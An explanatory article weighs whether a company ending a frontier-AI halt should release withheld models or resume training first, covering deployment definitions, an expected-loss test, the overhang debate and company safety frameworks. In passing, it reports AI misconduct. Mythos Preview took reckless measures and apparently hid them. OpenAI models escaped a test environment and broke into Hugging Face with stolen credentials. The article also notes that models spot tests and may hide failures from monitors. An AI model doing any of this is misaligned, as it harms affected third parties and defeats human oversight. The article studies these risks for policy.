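# Lifting an AI halt: releasing withheld models first or resuming training first

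## What a halt can stop, and the two orders of lifting it

A halt on frontier AI is a voluntary or mandatory stop to some or all of three activities: training models stronger than those that exist, releasing finished models, and developers' own use of their unreleased models. "Frontier" means at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Each activity can stop or restart without the others, so a company or government ending a halt has to choose what to restart first. One option is to release models that are already trained while keeping the limit on training. Another is to let training resume while keeping the new models inside the company.

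The best-known call for a halt covered only training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which drew more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and nine days later the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that people could keep using systems already on the market. Neither text has a rule for models that a company has trained but not yet put on sale, or for what its staff may do with them in the meantime. This gap probably looked small in 2023, but it is large now because companies do a good deal with a model before anyone outside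 can buy it.

### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a useful case because its safety document, the *System Card* (2026), gives dates for several of the steps.

In pretraining, the first stage of development, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material until it has absorbed a broad base of knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and creates a risk of theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, points out that this risk exists even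 if the company never uses the model.

The next stage, post-training, turns the raw model into a working assistant. Its most important technique is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Post-training used to be a minor final step, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains since early 2025 to it and to extra computation at the time of use. A halt on pretraining alone would therefore leave out much of what makes models stronger. Reinforcement learning also adds a new kind of risk, because the model may run code and use tools while it learns and so could do damage before it is deployed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while other work continued,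 citing the growing risks of developing and testing models internally.

Testing runs alongside training. Anthropic examined several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and gave outside groups access to look for dangerous abilities. Tests carry some of the same danger as reinforcement learning, since testers have to let the model act to learn how it behaves. Tests can also give false comfort, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test.

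Staff then start using the model for their own work. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic feared that it would damage the company's own infrastructure. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before opening a model to widespread internal use. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. According to a passage of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* excerpted in a forum post of the same title, staff came to trust the model and gave it wider permissions and less supervision than its predecessors, and on rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In a few cases, earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so.

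*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use is riskier than it sounds. A chatbot sold to the public typically has filters and narrow permissions, but inside the company the same model may run with fewer safeguards, read private code and launch training runs. An employee could also misuse it, and few outsiders would be able to notice. A model that does AI research can also speed up the development of its successor, a risk unlike any that comes from customer use.

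Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners. The model had shown that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Such a limited release adds the risk that a partner misuses the model or loses control of its access, but the company knows who the partners are.

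Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public, with safeguards that hand queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, dates the launch to June 9, fifteen weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. After a general release, a very large number of people could misuse the model, and the company can no longer know most of them.

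Such a gap between first use and release is common. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that developers usually use, test and revise a model internally for weeks or months before a possible public release.

### Whether "deployment" includes internal use

Many rules and pledges are written in terms of "deployment", which has no settled meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for both internal and external use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They also read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be interpreted to cover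 more than public or commercial release, though courts may prefer narrower interpretations.

California explicitly chose the narrow sense. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. By that definition, Anthropic had not deployed Mythos Preview during the six weeks its staff were using it. The law has separate rules for internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and must regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments on internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively".

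The European Union's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper interpret this as covering internal deployment. By contrast, a proposed US federal law would cover only access outside the developer's custody. Companies' own thresholds also differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has one level of dangerous capability that blocks deployment until safeguards are in place and a higher one that also requires safeguards during development.

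The effect of a deployment freeze, meaning a ban on releasing new models, depends on how it defines deployment. Under California's definition, a company's engineers could still work with an unreleased model every day. A broad definition that covers internal use would stop them.

Even a clear definition needs an identifiable moment at which it starts to apply. Kwon and Casper doubt that internal use always has one, because a developer can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, without any event that anybody would call deployment. Mythos Preview is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic held a review before internal use and can name the day that use began. A rule could require such a review. Without one, a regulator would struggle to tell when internal use had begun.

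### Release first and training first

Under release first, companies may release withheld models, which are models they have trained but not released, while the training limit stays. That limit is a ban or cap on training models stronger than existing ones, whether by pretraining or reinforcement learning. Under training first, companies may resume training but may not release new models. Both definitions leave open whether companies may use unreleased models internally, so each order has two versions.

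| Activity | Release first, internal use allowed | Release first, internal use barred | Training first, internal use allowed | Training first, internal use barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a stronger model | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Reinforcement learning that makes a model stronger | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Safety testing | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
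| Limited access for outside partners | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| General release of withheld models | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |

A ban on internal use restricts much less when withheld models are released first than when training resumes first. Under release first, the ban soon covers little, because staff can use a model on the same terms as customers once it is on sale. It still covers whatever the company has not released, such as a helpful-only version or a model awaiting clearance.

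If training resumes first, the policy's effect depends mostly on whether internal use is barred. If internal use is allowed, increasingly capable models can work on AI research without anyone outside the company having tried them. If it is barred, the company may train and test a new model but must then leave it in storage. These policies differ so much that an argument for or against "resuming training" means little unless it is clear which one is at issue.

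The activities in the table would overlap in practice. Safety testing is allowed in every column, but a long trial in which a model writes real code for real engineers is both a test and internal use. Preparing a model for release can also overlap with training. A withheld model may need more post-training first, for instance to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and this uses the same reinforcement learning that can make it more capable. A limit on *stronger* models would allow that work, but an inspector would need to look at what the training changed, which is harder than measuring how much computation it used. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the amount of computation that makes a model "frontier". A halt that capped total computation in that way would count safety training too.

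A training limit can also have exceptions. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause with no fixed end, proposes a way to approve certain training runs so that researchers could still learn from larger systems (*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*). Training could then resume one run at a time.

### Release that a company can withdraw, and release that it cannot

Releasing a model can mean hosting it or publishing its weights. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on servers it controls and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. If it instead publishes the weights, anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where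 nobody monitors it. Releasing withheld models first is therefore reversible only if the company hosts them, because a second halt could not withdraw published weights.

A METR essay on safety testing compares how easily a company can end different risks, though it doesn't discuss how to lift a halt. A company can end the misuse of a hosted model by taking it offline, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. Training is harder to undo, because once the weights exist someone may steal them, and an order to stop training doesn't prevent that. This is a point in favour of releasing the withheld models first, since their weights already exist and each new training run creates more that could be stolen. How much this matters depends on the company's security.

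Hosted release isn't fully reversible either. If a criminal has used a model to write an attack program, the program still works after the model goes offline. Customers can also save a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it can't by itself advance the frontier. But it can spread abilities to developers whom the halt doesn't bind, who would keep those abilities even if the company later withdrew the original model.

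The choice between the two orders therefore depends on three questions, and the answers may not all favor the same order. The first is which order produces better evidence about safety, since public use exposes a model to people its maker did not choose, while only new training can show how stronger models behave. The second is which order creates more pressure to take the next step before that evidence is available. The third is whether internal use should restart with training, with release, or under its own rule.

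## The reasoning for each order, with a worked model

A training limit and a deployment freeze protect against different dangers, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to slow frontier AI, calls step hazard and state hazard. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. State hazard is the danger of running a model that already exists, and it builds up with every month of use. A pause in training stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

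Releasing first adds to the state hazard, because far more people use the model, and postpones the step hazard. Training first incurs the step hazard immediately and keeps new models inside the company. Either way the company eventually does both, so the order matters only if something changes in between. People might learn that whichever comes second is too dangerous, or find a way to make it safer. Most of the disagreement is about which order makes these outcomes more likely.

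### The case for releasing withheld models first

A company has already trained its withheld models, so releasing them brings benefits without a new step in capability. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) expect "huge value" from spreading existing AI capabilities more widely. If automated AI research becomes too dangerous, they want companies to have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers or safety work. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, during which companies would spend all their computing power on serving customers. This is close to releasing withheld models first, although the proposal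 concerns existing models in general.

Release also produces evidence. In the economic theory paper *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways to learn about a new technology. Learning by doing comes from expanding the technology's use or development, which is risky because nobody can undo the expansion. Learning by waiting comes from the passage of time, but it delays the benefits. Releasing withheld models first allows some of both, because customers use a model in ways its developers never thought of, while capability stays fixed long enough for slow side effects to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't rank the two orders, because their model uses a single "technology level" for both deployment and development.

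*Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, argues that preparing society for more powerful systems mostly requires wide deployment, though alarming demonstrations can also help. The AI Futures Project sees a similar advantage in one of its proposals, which would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training. Companies would then probably release models to the public before using them to build successors, so outsiders would have some experience with the systems that were speeding up research.

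The usual reply is that old models may reveal little about stronger ones. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. The best available model is much stronger now, but any training limit creates the same problem. Researchers can't learn whether a more capable model would hide a long plan by testing one that can't carry out such a plan without help. In Gan's model, safety knowledge is a stock that protects every later AI model, and the results depend on how well that knowledge transfers. If it transfers badly, a year of trouble-free sales of one product mostly shows that that product was safe to sell.

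This reply is more convincing for flaws that would cause trouble with both the old model and a stronger one, such as weak security, careless permissions and alerts that staff ignore. A release can expose all of these, but not a flaw that depends on abilities the old model lacks.

Another problem is that time at a fixed level of capability only helps if somebody uses it to work on safety. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its normal rate when all computing power serves customers, and at just over twice the normal rate when the company moves its freed research computing into safety. These figures are assumptions, but it seems right that a company that releases its withheld models and then sells as much access as it can may reach the end of the halt having made little progress on safety.

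A company may also spend the halt preparing for the next training run. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate training data in advance, or pay an outside firm to produce it with the released model. It suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

### The case for resuming training first

An unreleased model has few users, and the company knows who they are. This matters most where a model helps attackers more than defenders. Fist and colleagues write that in cybersecurity, defenders with early access can find and fix software flaws before attackers get the model, but that "patching" of this kind looks much harder in biology. Keeping a model with dangerous biological skills inside the company could therefore prevent harm that early access for defenders would not.

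But an unreleased model can still do damage outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment, one newly released and the other a more capable research system unavailable to customers. They reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A ban on release would not have stopped the research system from doing this.

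The other main argument for training first is that it helps safety research. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if alignment is hard, a halt that relied on them alone might have to last a very long time. Carlsmith therefore thinks a halt should above all make room for alignment research, including research by AI systems, and should leave those systems enough computing power for it. AI Impacts adds that this benefit doesn't require a public release, since companies could share their models with safety researchers.

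The help that AI models give researchers is a weaker reason to resume training first than it seems, because the withheld models already exist. If staff may use those models internally, they have that help under either order, and release would extend it to outside researchers. Training first would add only the extra help from stronger models, and a ban on internal use would prevent most of that.

Outsiders see less if training resumes first. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its models internally determines which products exist later and when. They also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal systems to oversee them but can get it only through oversight.

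Maheshwari and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. The unreleased models would then pull further ahead of the public ones and become more attractive to thieves. Fist and colleagues add that a large gap could concentrate economic power in one company or give it an advantage in cyber operations, though they call these risks speculative. Under training first, even a careful company couldn't avoid such a gap, because training continues while release stops.

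Inspection could restore some visibility. The AI Futures Project proposes outside auditors with the kind of access privileged employees have. Resuming training first is much easier to defend if such auditors are already in place, and setting them up takes time.

The case for each order changes if a halt ends in stages. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes as before. In the scheme Carlsmith prefers, restraint applies again at each new level of capability, and developers have a realistic way to earn approval for the next one. The choice between release and training would then come up at each stage, and the answer could vary.

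Carlsmith is less optimistic about running such a scheme between rival countries, because approving the next step might require inspectors to see secret training methods, and each country would fear that the inspectors would leak them. Carlsmith doesn't compare the two orders, but this difficulty seems smaller for releases, because inspectors can learn a good deal about a finished model by using it, while for a planned training run they can examine only the plan for it.

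### A test based on expected loss

A small calculation with invented numbers can make the trade-off more precise, but it doesn't estimate how large the risks are.

Suppose a company's safety methods may contain a hidden flaw, for example a training technique that teaches models to conceal their mistakes. The flaw exists with probability q, and it affects both of the steps that the company wants to take. If it exists:

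- releasing the withheld model causes a loss D and reveals the flaw with probability d;
- training a stronger model causes a loss T and reveals the flaw with probability t.

If the first step reveals the flaw, the company cancels the second.

Under release first, a company with the flaw always loses D. It goes on to lose T only if the release fails to reveal the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − d. The expected loss is therefore

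q[D + (1 − d)T].

The same reasoning for training first gives

q[T + (1 − t)D].

Inside the brackets, both expressions start from D + T, the loss from taking both steps and learning nothing. Release first then saves dT, and training first saves tD. So release first is safer when dT is greater than tD. Dividing both sides by d and t turns this into

D/d < T/t.

D/d is the loss from a release divided by the chance that the release reveals the flaw, or roughly the loss per warning. T/t is the same ratio for training. The company should take the step with the lower ratio first. Neither ratio depends on q, the probability of the flaw, so people who disagree about q can still agree about the order.

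For example, let q = 0.1, T = 50, d = 0.5 and t = 0.3. D is 20 for a hosted release and 100 for publishing the weights, which the company can't undo.

| | Hosted release, D = 20 | Published weights, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, release first | 0.1 × [20 + 0.5 × 50] = 4.5 | 0.1 × [100 + 0.5 × 50] = 12.5 |
| Expected loss, training first | 0.1 × [50 + 0.7 × 20] = 6.4 | 0.1 × [50 + 0.7 × 100] = 12 |
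| D/d | 40 | 200 |
| T/t | about 167 | about 167 |

With a hosted release, releasing first is clearly safer. Training first would become safer only if d, the chance that the release reveals the flaw, fell from 50% to below 12%. With published weights, training first is slightly safer unless D exceeds about 83. But d might also be higher with published weights, because anyone can study them. If d rose to 0.7, the expected loss from releasing first would be 11.5, and releasing first would again be safer.

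A ban on internal use lowers T, because a model in storage can do less harm. It also lowers t, because staff who never work with a model are less likely to notice what is wrong with it. The ban improves the case for training first only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of a warning.

The calculation also assumes that the company notices every warning in time and acts on it. If it acted on only half of them, d and t would both halve. Releasing first would still be safer in the hosted example, but its advantage would shrink from 1.9 to 0.95. If the company never acted on warnings, the order would make no difference.

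The test counts losses but not benefits, which probably biases it against releasing first, since customers would get those benefits sooner that way. It also leaves out the harm of delaying stronger models.

Carlsmith offers a rough way to judge whether another year's delay is worthwhile. The average person's yearly risk of death is about 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would remove both risks completely, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects this to be easy for at least some years, though maybe not for decades. A long training limit is therefore justified only if safety progress continues, and there may not be enough progress if companies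 spend the whole period on sales.

The model also leaves out rivals. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country has a strong argument for racing if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and holding back may be the better choice even without an enforced agreement. A company or country that expects its rivals to keep training will therefore find it much harder to keep its own training limit while it waits for evidence from a release.

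Finally, some flaws may appear only in stronger models. Releasing older models wouldn't reveal these flaws, so they add the same expected loss to both orders, provided the company eventually trains the stronger models either way. This doesn't change which order the test favours, but it can make the comparison unimportant. For example, a flaw with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 500 would add 50 to each total, while the orders differ by only 1.9. But such flaws would count against releasing first if a successful release made the company less careful about the next training run.

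### How much a trouble-free release can prove

In the test, a release either reveals the flaw or doesn't, but a real company sees a growing number of sessions without a serious failure and has to decide how strongly that record suggests the model is safe. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which n independent trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

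To see why, suppose that each session fails with probability p. The chance that all n sessions go well is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

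With 100,000 independent sessions and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. If people used a popular model a billion times, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. The true number might be far smaller, or even zero, but the record can't rule out 30,000. To bring the limit down to 3 in a billion, the company would need a billion independent sessions without a failure.

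Wide release can supply records of that size from real use, which is a point in favour of releasing first. However, the sessions that provide the evidence also expose people to the risk. The AI Futures Project makes a related point about existential risk, arguing that assessors have to look ahead because they can't rely on past results when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable.

The rule also requires sessions to be independent, which they often aren't in AI use. If 100,000 sessions came from 1,000 customers who each repeated nearly the same task, they might contain no more information than 1,000 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 3 in 1,000. Deliberate attacks are an extreme case. Once one person finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards, thousands of others can copy it, and the earlier record no longer predicts what will happen.

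Future use must also resemble past use. A clean record in drafting emails is weak evidence that a model will run laboratory equipment safely. Some flaws might appear only in rare situations, such as when a model has a real opportunity to escape human control. A record without such situations puts no upper bound on the risk in them, however many sessions it contains.

The company must also notice failures when they happen. If its monitors catch only one failure in ten, the limit becomes ten times higher, or 30 in 100,000. If the flaw is that the model hides its failures, the monitors may catch none of them, in which case further sessions add no evidence about how often it fails.

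The rule also applies only while the model stays the same. Strictly, a company that changes the weights or the safeguards has to start counting again, though in practice some of the old evidence will probably still be relevant. The rule gives no limit for a stronger model from a new training run, because that is a different model. Releasing first can therefore produce excellent statistics about the withheld model, but the decision about training would still need other kinds of evidence.

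The shortcut has two smaller, purely mathematical limitations. It is imprecise for very short records. For ten clean trials it gives a limit of 30%, but the exact limit is about 26%. It also applies only while there have been no failures, and after a single failure in a long record the limit is about 4.7/n.

### The overhang argument

Releasing withheld models first keeps the training limit in place for longer. A well-known objection to such limits is that chips and training methods may keep improving during a halt, so companies could make a sudden jump when training resumes. AI Impacts calls this stored-up potential an overhang and measures it by how quickly leading companies could increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

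PauseAI quotes a version by Belrose that considers only hardware. The computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year halt and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the halt ended all at once, companies could use the whole improvement immediately. A one-year halt, though, would add only about a third.

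Besides cheaper chips, overhang comes from companies buying more chips and finding better methods. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the first figure could be anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a halt that reduces experiments, but notes that AI systems doing research could make them improve faster.

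Releasing withheld models first might create more overhang than a complete halt would, because developers could use the sales revenue to buy chips. The AI Futures Project also points out that staff could keep making models cheaper to run while training was stopped. In a discussion of international agreements, it compares computing power not being used for capability work to "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast advance if the agreement collapsed.

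Training first avoids most of this, but stronger models accumulate inside the company, and the public may meet several generations of progress at once when release resumes. The choice of order therefore partly determines whether the sudden jump comes in training, which leaves developers less time to understand each new model, or in release, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

Critics of the overhang argument question whether the jump would happen. AI Impacts says it would happen only if the limit ended suddenly or companies evaded it, and if progress could catch up with where it would otherwise have been. Full catch-up is doubtful because developers learn from each training run. A run using 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had done one using 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also attracts money and talent and provides tools for further research, so a halt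 slows the inputs to later progress. This last point is weaker under release first, because the newly released models would keep bringing in revenue.

The argument has little historical support. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) concludes that there are none. The discussion of that essay mentions land speed records as a partial exception, but the faster progress didn't last. AI Impacts doubts that any close historical parallel to AI exists, however, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that AI would behave the same way.

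*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful on net from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. Suppose that a one-year halt leads to a burst of progress that recovers eight months. Dangerous models still arrive four months later than they would have without the halt. To show net harm, a critic has to argue that the months lost were more valuable than the months gained. AI Impacts gives a reason to think they might be. Time is most valuable when models are close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have better tools and a clearer idea of the problem. A halt that adds time now and removes it later could therefore do net harm even if it delays dangerous models overall.

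How the limit ends probably matters more than how long it lasts. PauseAI would also pause the relevant hardware research, but a government could instead control how fast companies use the extra computing power. In Gan's scenario, a company's total computing power quadruples in a year. A company that normally uses half of it to make models more capable could resume after a year's halt by using an eighth, and would then follow exactly its old path, one year late. If it went back to using half, it would have four times as much computing power for research as at the same point on its old path, and would at first advance twice as fast. A research compute cap, which limits the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable, could prevent that jump. In practice, the cap would have to be below an eighth, because Gan's calculation leaves out any improvement in methods during the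 halt.

Koh and Sanguanmoo reach a related conclusion from a more abstract model. They prove that regulators get the best guarantee against the worst case by capping how much a technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as they learn more. This holds even when the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. AI Impacts similarly recommends limiting training through safety audits of training runs or a gradually rising ceiling, rather than a ceiling that ends after a while.

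## Which stage existing rules and proposals reopen first

Most rules and proposals for frontier AI do not specify which stage should reopen first after a halt, but the conditions they attach to each stage imply an order. If a company must meet one condition to train a model and a further condition to sell it, training can restart first. If a rule limits training but not sales, the company can release its withheld models while the limit holds. On this reading, OpenAI's framework mostly allows training to resume first, while the proposals for a general slowdown mostly allow release first. Both have complications, especially over internal use.

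### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) measures dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model rates High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

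OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, but it can continue developing the model with security controls against theft. A model rated Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI has stopped training a Critical model. It needs safeguards for the development stage to restart training, and to sell the model it also needs safeguards against misuse by customers. Training can therefore restart before release or together with it, but not after it. The wording may make an early restart even easier because, read literally, it ends the halt once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, although another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development.

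This argument applies only to a single model, though. OpenAI rates each model separately, so it could sell an older withheld model rated High while a newer one rated Critical stays halted. When a halt ends, a company has to choose whether to release an old model or start a new training run first, and the framework doesn't set that order. In practice, the order would probably depend on which set of safeguards the engineers finished first.

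The first version of the framework had a similar structure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing at the time in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked that it set one threshold for deployment and another for further training. Separate thresholds make sense if the main danger is that customers misuse a model, since a model in training has no customers, but they make less sense if the danger is what the model does by itself or what it helps staff to build.

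The second version partly covers these dangers. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. But a High rating in self-improvement, given when a model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, requires only security controls. Staff could therefore use such a model to build its successor while the company worked on the safeguards needed to sell it.

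The Critical threshold for self-improvement is further off. One sign of it is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a model that causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. If OpenAI relied on the second sign, it would stop only after several months of very fast research.

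In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but complained that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that they work. If a halt ends once safeguards are "sufficient" and that word has no fixed meaning, the people who decide when to restart also define the condition for restarting. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

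### The rewrite after August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company is doing this because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. The company also said it would introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

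The break-in showed that a rule triggered by a capability rating fails when the company rates a model too low. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, which takes about 20% more computing power. The new rule still depends on a judgement about capability, but a company is less likely to misjudge whether a model meets a threshold when the threshold is low.

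The old thresholds remained in use during the rewrite. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first of its models to reach that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed also requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

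If OpenAI adopts that condition, restarting training will become harder, but a single model will probably still meet the conditions for research before those for external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards that change at each stage. In research, the company contains models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

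### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the common pattern

Companies other than OpenAI also have commitments to stop training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as a common element a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put suitable protections in place. Such a commitment makes restarting training depend on protections and doesn't require the company to release anything first.

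These policies also cover who decides. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, corporate councils would review a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. A procedure like this can lead to either order, because the councils could approve resuming training, releasing a model, or neither.

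Anthropic has since added a rule that does affect the order. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The rule doesn't by itself restrict sales, so Anthropic could in principle sell a model on the day it was finished and use it for that research two weeks later. That would reverse the usual sequence, in which staff use a model before customers do.

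### What the law requires

California's SB 53 does not require a regulator's approval at any stage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted it among the "transparency" laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. A company ending a voluntary halt in California could resume training and release its withheld models on the same day, as long as it published and followed its own safety framework.

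OpenAI intends its published *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers much smaller disasters than the company's Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If the company decides that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, that one decision allows it to approve the model for continued development and internal use, and to deploy it.

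OpenAI's rules are closer to training first than this single test, which appears to open everything at once. If a model fails the test, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has reduced the risk, but that passage includes no matching promise to stop training or internal use. The processes also apply mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

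European rules can nevertheless give a regulator information before a model goes on sale. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, and contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. One of the models involved was a research system that no customer could use. If training resumes first, such reports will be among the few ways for outsiders to learn that something has gone wrong. Because they arrive after the incident, they can help justify a second halt but can't help decide whether the first should end.

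The US federal government has concentrated on release and on inspection. A White House plan to vet models before wide release would apply only at the last stage, so a company could keep training while it waited for clearance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns inspection. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's own move to bring in outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have. Such evaluators could report on training, internal use or release, so they would be useful whether release or training resumed first, but without the power to stop anything, they could not keep a stage closed.

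### Amodei's two proposals

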